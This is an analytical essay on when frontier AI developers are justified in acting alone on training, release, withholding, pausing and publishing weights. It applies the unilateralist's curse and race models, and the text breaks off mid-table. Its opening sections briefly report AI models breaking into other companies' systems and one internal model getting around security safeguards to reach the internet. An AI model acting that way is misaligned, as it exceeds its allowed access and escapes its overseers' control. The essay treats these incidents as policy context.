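# When an AI developer may act alone: the standards for unilateral safety and deployment decisions

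## What it means for an AI developer to act alone

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. It mostly decides for itself whether to train a stronger model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to sell, delay or withhold it. These decisions also affect people who have no part in them. For example, releasing a model that is good at breaking into software could expose a hospital that runs old programs to attack, but withholding it could prevent a security firm from using it to repair those programs.

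Unilateral action is a decision that one organisation makes on its own judgement, without others' consent, and that substantially affects people outside it. A developer that consults ten outside experts and then decides for itself has still acted alone. Holding back can also be unilateral. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative, whatever the other members want. Their examples of spoiling include the veto in the United Nations Security Council, and they regard spoiling as the same problem in reverse. By that reasoning, a developer acts alone when it releases a model its peers think too dangerous, and also when it stays out of a testing scheme that works only if everyone joins.

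The question became pressing in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the start-up Hugging Face. According to KTVU's local television report *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models before the end of September. That year, developers also withheld, released, shelved and delayed frontier models largely on their own authority.

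### From training to release

Making a frontier model starts with pretraining. Engineers feed a very large body of text and other data through a neural network and adjust its weights, the parameters that help determine how the model processes information, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains. In post-training, they shape the result into an assistant that behaves as they intend. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example of the later steps because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the dates. A system card is a developer's published account of what a model can do and how the company tested it. Anthropic evaluated successive snapshots of the model during training. Early signs of unusual ability worried the company, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, to be more confident that the model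 would not damage internal systems. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, began on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and announced that only selected partners would have access.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before publishing its account of the model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list the privileged tasks that developers give such models: AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining development infrastructure. Some researchers call a model internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock and colleagues object that this definition excludes models that a company sells and also uses for its own research.

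Outsiders see little of how developers use their systems internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system externally. The earlier primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that internal use is a loophole in rules meant to limit large-scale risk. California and the European Union have partial exceptions. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used a model to develop others. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a developer should disclose about an internal deployment.

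A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passes that threshold and applied strong safeguards anyway, including classifiers that screen the model's use in real time. Specialists inside the company document their findings, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Such a policy does not cover every large decision. Anthropic notes in the model's system card that the policy's requirements were not the reason it kept Mythos Preview from general release, so the company made that decision on its own judgement.

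An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have done similar work on safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies then strengthened. In September 2026 both companies promised to go further and accept embedded evaluators, who have continuing, employee-like access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, that means offices, access badges and company laptops. It does not include blocking power, the authority to stop a training run or a release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues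 (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

### Going ahead, holding back and refusing a use

Going ahead covers training a stronger model, deploying it internally, releasing it and publishing its weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Customers use a hosted model like this one over the internet, and it runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards.

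Holding back covers withholding a model, staging access to it and pausing work. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and staged access through a programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and mentions over 40 further organisations. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the company said that wider use of such models depended on safeguards able to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that Anthropic had earlier delayed its first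 Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the technology's safety properties.

A developer refuses a use when it supplies a model but forbids or technically blocks something that a customer or government wants to do with it. Anthropic's terms restrict the Glasswing partners to cybersecurity, so a partner bank may not use Mythos Preview to write its trading software. The safeguards on Fable 5 keep ordinary programmers from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology.

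One announcement can include several unilateral decisions. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, used it internally, and supplied it to partners, whom it allowed to use the model for only one purpose. Each decision needs its own justification, because withholding the model from the public does not show that six weeks of internal use were safe.

### What sets the burden of justification

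How much justification a developer owes for acting alone depends on who would be harmed if the developer is wrong, whether the developer can undo the act, whether others can undo or copy it, and how much time there is to consult.

The harm from going ahead with a release falls largely on people outside the developer. Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about, so a careless release would put most computer owners at risk. Holding back costs the developer revenue first, but it also affects outsiders. Organisations outside Project Glasswing had to wait for a tool that its partners were already using to repair their software.

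A developer or a government can take away hosted access to a model. According to the announcements in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls. But ending access does not undo what users have already done with the model. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even reversible mistakes waste resources, and that the damage may occur before anyone notices the problem. Their example of an irreversible mistake is Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, which gave the country one of its worst pests. Internal deployment is partly reversible, because a company can switch an internal model off quickly, but the code and training data it produced may by then be part of its successor. Rosenbacke and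 colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions exists only if someone can prevent or constrain them beforehand.

When one company withholds a model, a rival can cancel much of the effect by releasing a comparable one. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competitors may also copy what a developer does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes they will imitate responsible practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". But they can imitate a reckless release just as easily, and a developer should count that imitation among the effects of its own release.

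Even similar acts can leave a developer with different amounts of time to consult. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Nobody would want the company to convene a panel before responding to such an incident. Anthropic's November delay, which Amodei says followed no incident, left far more time for discussion. Emergencies rarely determine release dates, although some developers might treat a rival's launch as one.

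| Act | Who bears the harm of a wrong judgement | Can the developer undo it? | Can others undo or copy it? | Time to consult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Potentially anyone | No | Nobody can undo it; anyone can copy the model | Ample |
| Hosted release | Users and the wider public | Access yes, past harm no | A government may restrict it; rivals may follow | Usually ample |
| Training and internal deployment | The developer, and the public if control fails | Partly | Hard to undo, since few outsiders know of it; rivals may follow | Usually ample |
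| Withholding or staged access | People left without the model | Yes | A rival can undo it by releasing | Usually ample |
| Delaying or pausing | The developer and would-be users | Yes, except for the lost time | A rival can undo it by carrying on | None in an emergency, otherwise weeks |
| Refusing a use | The customer and those it serves | Yes | The customer may find another supplier | Ample before a contract, less in a crisis |

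Publishing weights and delaying a release sit at opposite ends of this scale. Once strangers hold copies of a model, the developer cannot withdraw it, fix a weakness in its safeguards or cut off a criminal user. A government cannot do so either, because there is no single service to shut down. Bostrom and colleagues describe a comparable case from the late 1970s, when staff at the magazine *Progressive* pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and printed it. They believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than disclosure would. Whether or not they were right, they could not have taken the information back. A developer considering publishing weights is in much the same position. It can usually wait some months and ask others first, so it has little excuse for not doing so.

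A developer that delays a release bears much of the loss itself, can end the delay when it likes, and leaves every rival free to carry on. If Anthropic's six-week delay turns out to have been pointless, the world will have received one company's next model six weeks late. Amodei calls such a delay "very substantial" in a race this close, and the loss is more than commercial if the model would have helped medical research. But that loss is limited, and the harm from published weights may not be. So it seems reasonable to let a developer delay on a well-founded suspicion, but to ask for strong evidence of safety before it publishes weights.

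These placements hold for typical cases. Publishing a weak model's weights adds little if equally capable models are already public, and delaying a model's release could do serious harm if it were the only quick way to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

### Permission and justification

Most of these decisions are lawful. The Los Angeles Times observes that the leading companies could in theory slow their models at any time, and Amodei describes the steps Anthropic has taken as "voluntary and unilateral". The law determines whether a court or an agency can hold a decision against the company, but not whether the company should have made it alone. The people who bear the risk have reason to care about that even when no statute protects them.

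Whether a developer made a good decision is a separate question from whether it was entitled to make that decision without anyone's agreement. The release of Fable 5 might have been good on balance even if a regulator should have had a part in the decision, and a company might be entitled to delay a release even if the delay is a mistake. A good outcome does not settle either question, since a developer can release a model on weak evidence and be lucky. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a review after serious harm should judge the decision by whether the company disclosed its evidence, stated its uncertainty and answered warnings in writing.

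The law can leave one developer to make a decision that will substantially affect people who have not consented to it. The question is when the developer is justified in deciding on its own judgement, and when it should wait for others or hand the decision over. Good intentions help justify acting alone, but less than one might expect, because several other developers with equally good intentions may be considering the same step.

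## Why one developer's sincere judgement can mislead

Suppose five developers have each trained a model that is good at finding software flaws, and each is deciding whether to publish its weights. All five want to do what is best for the world. Four conclude that publishing would do more harm than good. The fifth considers the question just as honestly, reaches the opposite conclusion and publishes. If the four were right, the world suffers the harm even though nobody acted in bad faith or was unusually careless.

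When several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, someone takes it too often, because the most optimistic of them decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and so to overpay.

### How the risk grows with the number of developers

In the model, a step has a true value v, which is positive if the step would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Each of n actors estimates v with some error and acts if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and average out to zero, and their typical size (the standard deviation) is σ. If they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, a single actor goes ahead with probability Φ(v/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. All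 n actors hold back with probability (1 − Φ(v/σ))^n, which gives:

P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − Φ(v/σ))^n

Suppose a step has v = −1 and σ = 1, which makes the harm as large as one typical error. Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so a developer who was the only one able to act would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. If five developers could act, each would hold back with probability 0.84, and all five would hold back with probability 0.84^5, or about 0.42. At least one would therefore take the harmful step about 58% of the time.

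The five developers can bring the risk back to 16% if each acts only when its estimate is above about 0.83σ, rather than whenever it is positive.

| Developers able to act | Chance that at least one takes the harmful step | Estimate each must require to keep that chance at 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | above 0 |
| 2 | 29% | above 0.39σ |
| 5 | 58% | above 0.83σ |
| 10 | 82% | above 1.12σ |
| 20 | 97% | above 1.38σ |

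The higher bar rarely blocks a clearly good step, because only one developer needs to act. If v is +1, at least one of the five will still go ahead more than 98% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate the bar that gives the best average results when nobody knows whether a step is good or bad. It is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, so on their assumptions five developers should be even stricter than the table suggests.

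A developer can be too quick to refuse as well as too quick to release, because the same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one actor can block a good project. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Suppose that a shared scheme for testing models works only if all five developers join, and that its true value is +1. Each developer has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a bad idea, so the scheme fails 58% of the time. To correct for this, each should refuse only if its estimate is below −0.83σ.

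### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, an actor in this position should give weight to the group's judgement and become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The principle doesn't forbid acting alone. They describe three ways to follow it: collective deliberation, meta-rationality and moral deference.

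Collective deliberation means that developers share their evidence, such as test results, and their reasoning before deciding. This might reveal that the four cautious developers know of an attack that the fifth never tried. But talking takes time, and a developer may not know who else has a comparable model. Sharing the evidence may also be dangerous, as it would be with a list of unrepaired software flaws. And people who have seen the same facts can still disagree about whether a risk is worth taking.

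Meta-rationality means correcting one's own estimate for the curse, which a developer can do without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think the item is worth, because winning would suggest that they had overestimated it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to scientists who can each publish a risky paper. A scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, so she should ask how good the paper would be given that all her colleagues have decided against it. If there are at least three equally reliable scientists and the others follow their own impressions, their silence outweighs her favourable impression and she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they think, so she can't learn anything from the others' silence.

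The essay's solution is for a scientist with a favourable impression of a paper to publish it only some of the time. If there are fifteen scientists, their impressions are right 75% of the time, and the paper is as likely to be good as bad, each scientist with a favourable impression should publish about 15% of the time. A harmful paper would then come out in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if all fifteen followed their own impressions and about 2% if they took a majority vote. Careful private reasoning therefore helps a great deal, but much less than asking the others.

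The correction is also hard to make. The developer needs some idea of how many others there are and how reliable they are, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the value of a real decision rarely comes as a single number. The LessWrong essay cites evidence that firms bidding in federal auctions behave quite rationally, but those firms bid often and find out what they bought. A frontier developer makes only a few comparable releases and may never learn how much harm each one did. It could still make a rough correction by assuming that its estimate is too favourable by almost the usual error in such estimates, and releasing only if the release still looks worthwhile.

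Under moral deference, a developer keeps its own opinion but lets the group decide what it does. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as "comply in action, defy in thought". The developer could follow an existing law or custom, or call for a majority vote and abide by it. When no vote is possible, it could act only if it expects that a majority would approve. In the example of the five developers, a majority would wrongly approve the harmful step only 3% of the time. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when a large group of them agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

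Deference fails if developers defer to the wrong group or institution. If every developer defers to its own national law, the most permissive country decides for everyone. A vote among the companies able to build a dangerous model leaves out the public and anyone who thought such models too dangerous to build. A company might also take part in the vote while intending to ignore the result. And conformity can strengthen groups that ought to be weaker. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see break up. Five AI companies that learned to defer to one another on safety might also find it easier to agree on matters where their customers want them to compete.

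### Objections

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse matters in most of life. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should usually pass it on to the next stage of development even if her rivals wouldn't, because many later stages are designed to catch such mistakes. Markets and courts also produce tolerable results from people who are individually biased. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of disaster, badly regulated areas and new technologies. He wrote that future AI, unlike the AI of 2016, would fit all three descriptions.

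His point about disasters implies that the curse is worse than the worked example suggests. Disasters are rare, so there is little data about them, and people who rely on different theories reach very different conclusions, which means a larger σ in the formula. If σ is 2 instead of 1, a single developer will judge the same harmful step worth taking 31% of the time, and at least one of five developers will do so 84% of the time.

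Regulation has changed somewhat since Armstrong wrote. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the disclosure of Claude Mythos pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry. A developer can be less strict with itself if it must later pass a check that has the power to correct its mistake. But it shouldn't count outside evaluators who can only advise it as such a check.

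Another objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. *The Unilateralist's Curse* concedes that the principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing. It also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others as examples. It argues that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of coming up with a better idea, and that a general rule in favour of conformity would only slow progress further.

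Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest including people outside the government in the group, many of whom would have voted for Ellsberg's leak. Their most interesting reply is that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. If so, whether to resist it now depends on whether that respect is still excessive. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. Bets on science have turned out well so far, but they were connected, so they may amount to one large bet that happened to win.

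I expect the pressure on AI developers to favour releasing a model. Galileo and Ellsberg risked prison by going public, while a company that launches a powerful model earns money and attention.

 The person at such a company who most resembles Ellsberg is the employee who objects to the launch.

The model also assumes that developers' errors are independent, which is doubtful for companies that hire from the same pool and run similar tests. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies have started to measure a model's risk against what competitors' models already make possible, which makes their judgements depend on their rivals. Developers also use AI models to evaluate other models, and AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350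 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found shared failure modes in three nominally independent AI systems.

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because five companies that think alike behave more like one. If half of the variance in each developer's error is common to all five, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority wrongly approves it rises from 3% to about 11%. Agreement among similar companies is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a developer learns more by consulting someone who works differently.

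Commercial motives are a more serious omission. The curse arises even among actors who care only about the common good, and real developers also need revenue. According to a passage posted on Willison's weblog in June 2026, a developer recovers much of the enormous cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs it money. Suppose this pressure raises every developer's estimate by 1. The harmful step then looks good to each of them half the time, and at least one of five takes it 97% of the time. A majority vote among the five, or acting on the average of their estimates, would lower that to 50%. This is still far above the 3% for a majority vote without the commercial pressure, because neither method removes a bias that all five share.

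Money can also bias a developer towards caution, at least about other companies' products. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) complains that self-interest has taken over the debate on all sides. The closed companies may still be right about the danger, but developers voting on whether to publish weights would partly be voting on one another's business.

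### Where the curse applies

Publishing weights fits the model closely because several developers may be able to do it, only one needs to, and nobody can reverse it. Some developers defend open release as a way of spreading control over AI. *Democratising AI* (2023) discusses how Emad Mostaque of Stability AI made this argument for his company's models, and notes that he was not addressing who should make such a high-stakes decision. One company still decided to publish the weights, even though publication lets many people use an AI model.

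The first release of a dangerous capability also fits well, even if the developer keeps the weights. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that can release a new model to everyone or give it to defenders first. Across several generations of models, giving defenders early access was the better choice in 80% to 95% of simulated draws. The figure was highest for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where the median head start was 12 rounds of the game. Defenders benefit during the head start because attackers are still using the previous generation. But another developer could end it by releasing a comparable model publicly, so the least cautious developer may decide how long it lasts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same worry about AI development as a whole.

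The theoretical model applies much less to later releases, because releasing another AI system may change little once a comparable one is public. Whether that excuses the second developer is a separate question.

The unilateralist's curse applies poorly to a developer that pauses alone. If one of five developers stops training, the other four can carry on, so the most pessimistic developer does not decide for the group. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international coordination on the pace of AI development. They argue, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, that no company or country can slow development alone. A pause might still be a mistake, but the curse gives a developer little reason to distrust its own judgement that it should stop.

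If developers will pause only if all of them do, a single developer can prevent the pause by refusing to join. A developer can also block a joint plan by withholding something the plan needs, for as long as nobody else can supply it.

### Checks before acting alone

A developer can start by counting how many others could have taken the same step. It should leave out those that are far from being able to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but few of those could train a frontier model. The developer should also count those that will soon be able to act. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, with the weights to follow, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimated that the lead of closed or American models had shrunk from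 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. A developer that is alone today may have four peers by the end of the year. Even a developer that avoids the curse because it has no peers still has the ordinary 16% chance of being wrong.

The developer should then find out why the others have not acted. They may still be training their models, or may never have considered the step. A company that makes its money from hosted models has a business reason to keep its weights private, so its doing so is little evidence about safety. If others were able to act and had an incentive to, but considered it and declined, that is real evidence against going ahead. The evidence is somewhat weaker if they declined only because they were already correcting for the unilateralist's curse.

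The simplest way for a developer to learn what the others know is to ask them. If the details are too dangerous to share, the developer can ask a narrower question, such as whether anyone has seen a particular safeguard fail. It can also ask an evaluator that has tested several companies' models. Before acting against the judgement of peers who have seen the same evidence, the developer should be able to write down which fact or argument they have missed. If it can't, it should wait, because it may simply be the most optimistic member of the group.

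## Testing the argument that others will build it anyway

A developer that can't say what its more cautious peers have missed may still argue for going ahead on the grounds that if it holds back, someone else will build the same thing with less care. This is the counterfactual argument, the claim that an act adds little or no risk because others would do the same or worse anyway. Developers use it to defend training frontier models at all, and to defend particular releases.

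Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives an unusually full version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that declining to build AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. In the essay's second part, he also claims that a company that builds carefully could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist.

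A careful developer might bring benefits by taking a lead that a careless one would otherwise hold. It can also do safety research on the most capable models and publish methods that rivals adopt. Rivals may also copy its practices. Amodei hopes for this and calls it a race to the top. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He says the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Displacing a rival and improving its practices are therefore separate benefits, and a developer needs separate evidence for each.

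### The break-even condition

Displacement is the easier benefit to put into numbers. A race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, assumes that the developer with the highest score wins and that only the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. On that assumption, joining the race helps only if:

(chance of being first that moves from a careless rival to oneself) × (rival's risk − own risk) > risk added by speeding everyone up

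Suppose a careful developer would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built the system first, and its rival would have a 30% chance. If the careful developer joins the race and takes 20 percentage points of the rival's chance of being first, it lowers the overall risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points (20% × 10 points). But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and that adds 3 points, joining raises the overall risk by 1 point, even though the careful developer is safer than its rival.

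Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Risk saved | Risk added by speed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | 3 points | 1 point worse |
| Half of the 20 points come from a rival that is equally careful | 1 point | 3 points | 2 points worse |
| Competition raises the careful developer's own risk to 25% | 1 point | 3 points | 2 points worse |
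| The careful developer's risk is only 10% | 4 points | 3 points | 1 point better |
| Rivals keep 80% of the chance of being first, and copying good practices lowers their risk by 2 points | 3.6 points | 3 points | 0.6 points better |

The condition favors the newcomer because it assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes instead that a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all. Under that assumption, even a careful newcomer adds a source of risk. If two developers each have an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 28%. Adding a third developer with a 5% chance raises the total to about 31%, even though its chance is a third of either rival's. To bring the total below its original level, the newcomer would have to reduce each rival's chance from 15% to below 12.8%.

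### Evidence for each term

To estimate how much staying out would change who is likely to be first, a developer needs to know who would take its place. Its customers, researchers and chips might go to the most careless rival, but they might equally go to one that resembles it. A developer that fears authoritarian governments can easily compare itself with the wrong rival. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If one of several American companies dropped out, another would probably take its place, and the Chinese developers would still be behind. The fear is a reason to preserve the American lead, but it does little to show that any one company needs to be part of it.

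"Others will do it anyway" also leaves out when they will do it. If a rival would take the same step in six months, taking it now adds six months of exposure. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. By then, Anthropic's partners had had months to repair their software.

The argument is much stronger once a comparable model is already public, because a developer can test that model instead of guessing at a rival's plans. But the two models have to be comparable in how people can use them as well as in what they can do, so a rival's hosted model with strong safeguards does little to justify publishing weights.

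The difference in risk is harder to judge, because every developer has reasons to think itself the careful one. It knows its own precautions in detail and hears about its rivals' mostly when they fail. Suppose three developers each put their own risk at 20% and the others' at 30%, when the true figure for all three is 27%. Each will think it reduces the risk by getting ahead, but changing which developer leads doesn't reduce it, and rushing makes all three more dangerous.

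Better evidence would come from outsiders who test several companies' models and safeguards by the same methods. It also helps to look at what a developer did when caution cost it money. Constantin reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said cost Anthropic commercially. One was to wait before the general release of Mythos, which Amodei thinks used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The list is the company's account of itself, but outsiders can check the dates. The break-ins by Anthropic's own models count against the company, though Amodei describes them as similar to those by OpenAI's models but less severe. I take this record as evidence of some difference between the companies, but not a large one.

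The race itself can also shrink or widen the difference. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Players in an idealised game aren't companies, but the result suggests that overtaking a careless rival may make it more careless. The leader may also become less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that fear of a rival gaining a decisive lead could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. A competitor clause would permit this, because it lets a developer relax a safeguard that its rivals lack, or relax one because they are close behind. When a developer estimates the difference, it should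 therefore use the risk it expects to run under pressure, which may be higher than the risk it runs today.

### What extra speed costs

Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but that its lead also accelerates the field. How much harm that acceleration does depends on what people would do with the additional time if progress were slower.

Gan models the risk of catastrophe between the time AI automates machine-learning engineering and the time it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the danger in any month rises with AI's capability and rate of improvement, and falls as safety research accumulates. A year of safety research at the usual rate reduces all later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Three racing developers get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a common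 rule on how much computing power each may devote to capability research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

Near the racing pace, a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, which reduces the 75% by roughly 2 percentage points. On those figures, a developer whose entry brought the whole field forward by one month would cancel the 2 points it saved in the earlier example.

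Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates. Whether slower progress reduces risk also depends on the assumptions. If the danger came only from having capable models in use, and not from improving them quickly, slower progress could add risk by prolonging the exposure. A developer that thinks its speed is harmless should say which of these assumptions it rejects.

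It also has an incentive to get this term wrong. In the model, each developer bears only part of the danger that its speed adds but keeps the commercial benefit of arriving early. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule to the contest for commercial leadership, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Each added competitor makes the others race harder, even one that joins intending to be careful and keeps all its promises.

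### Whether rivals copy good practices

If displacement alone doesn't make up for the added speed, the case for joining depends on making rivals safer. There is some evidence that joining does this. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei wrote in 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies similar to Anthropic's on disclosing how they test their models. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that when Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within days to do the same.

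A developer can count only the improvement that its presence at the frontier caused. Rivals might have adopted a practice anyway because of a law, a customer's demands or an embarrassing incident. They might also adopt it in name only. Amodei himself warned in 2025 that companies' incentive to disclose might change as models became more powerful, and that legislation might be needed to keep them disclosing.

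Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, objects that Anthropic draws others into racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as into better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's own practices "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can lead on safety from second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying in a footnote to his essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. This weakens the argument for being first, because a developer that could keep most of its influence while staying a few months behind should count only the extra influence it would gain by leading as a benefit of doing so.

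The same applies to safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers collaborate on it to avoid a race to the bottom. If a developer could do its research on a partner's model, it wouldn't need to build a stronger model of its own for that purpose. It might still need its own model to study how training choices affect behaviour, but it should say which experiments require one.

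### A prediction that developers help make true

Developers who make the counterfactual argument take their rivals' behaviour as fixed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, treats it as something developers can influence. The paper describes responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by being less careful. Much of the later debate about racing shares this framing. The paper builds on the race to the bottom that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described, where one company spends less on safety to move faster and the others follow to keep up.

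In their two-company version, a company can cooperate by developing responsibly or defect by failing to. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. Cooperation pays if:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is the company's payoff if both it and its rival cooperate by being careful, b if only the company is careful, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is. If a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, the company should be careful when it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two thirds. If fines for carelessness reduced c to 6, a chance above one half would be enough. If c were 12, the company would do better by being careless, however likely its rival was to be careful.

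Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation. My reading of how far each holds in 2026 is in the last column.

| Factor | Meaning | Does it hold in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A developer expects the others to be careful (p is high) | Somewhat on outside testing, little on speed |
| Shared upside | All gain a great deal if all are careful (a is high) | Largely |
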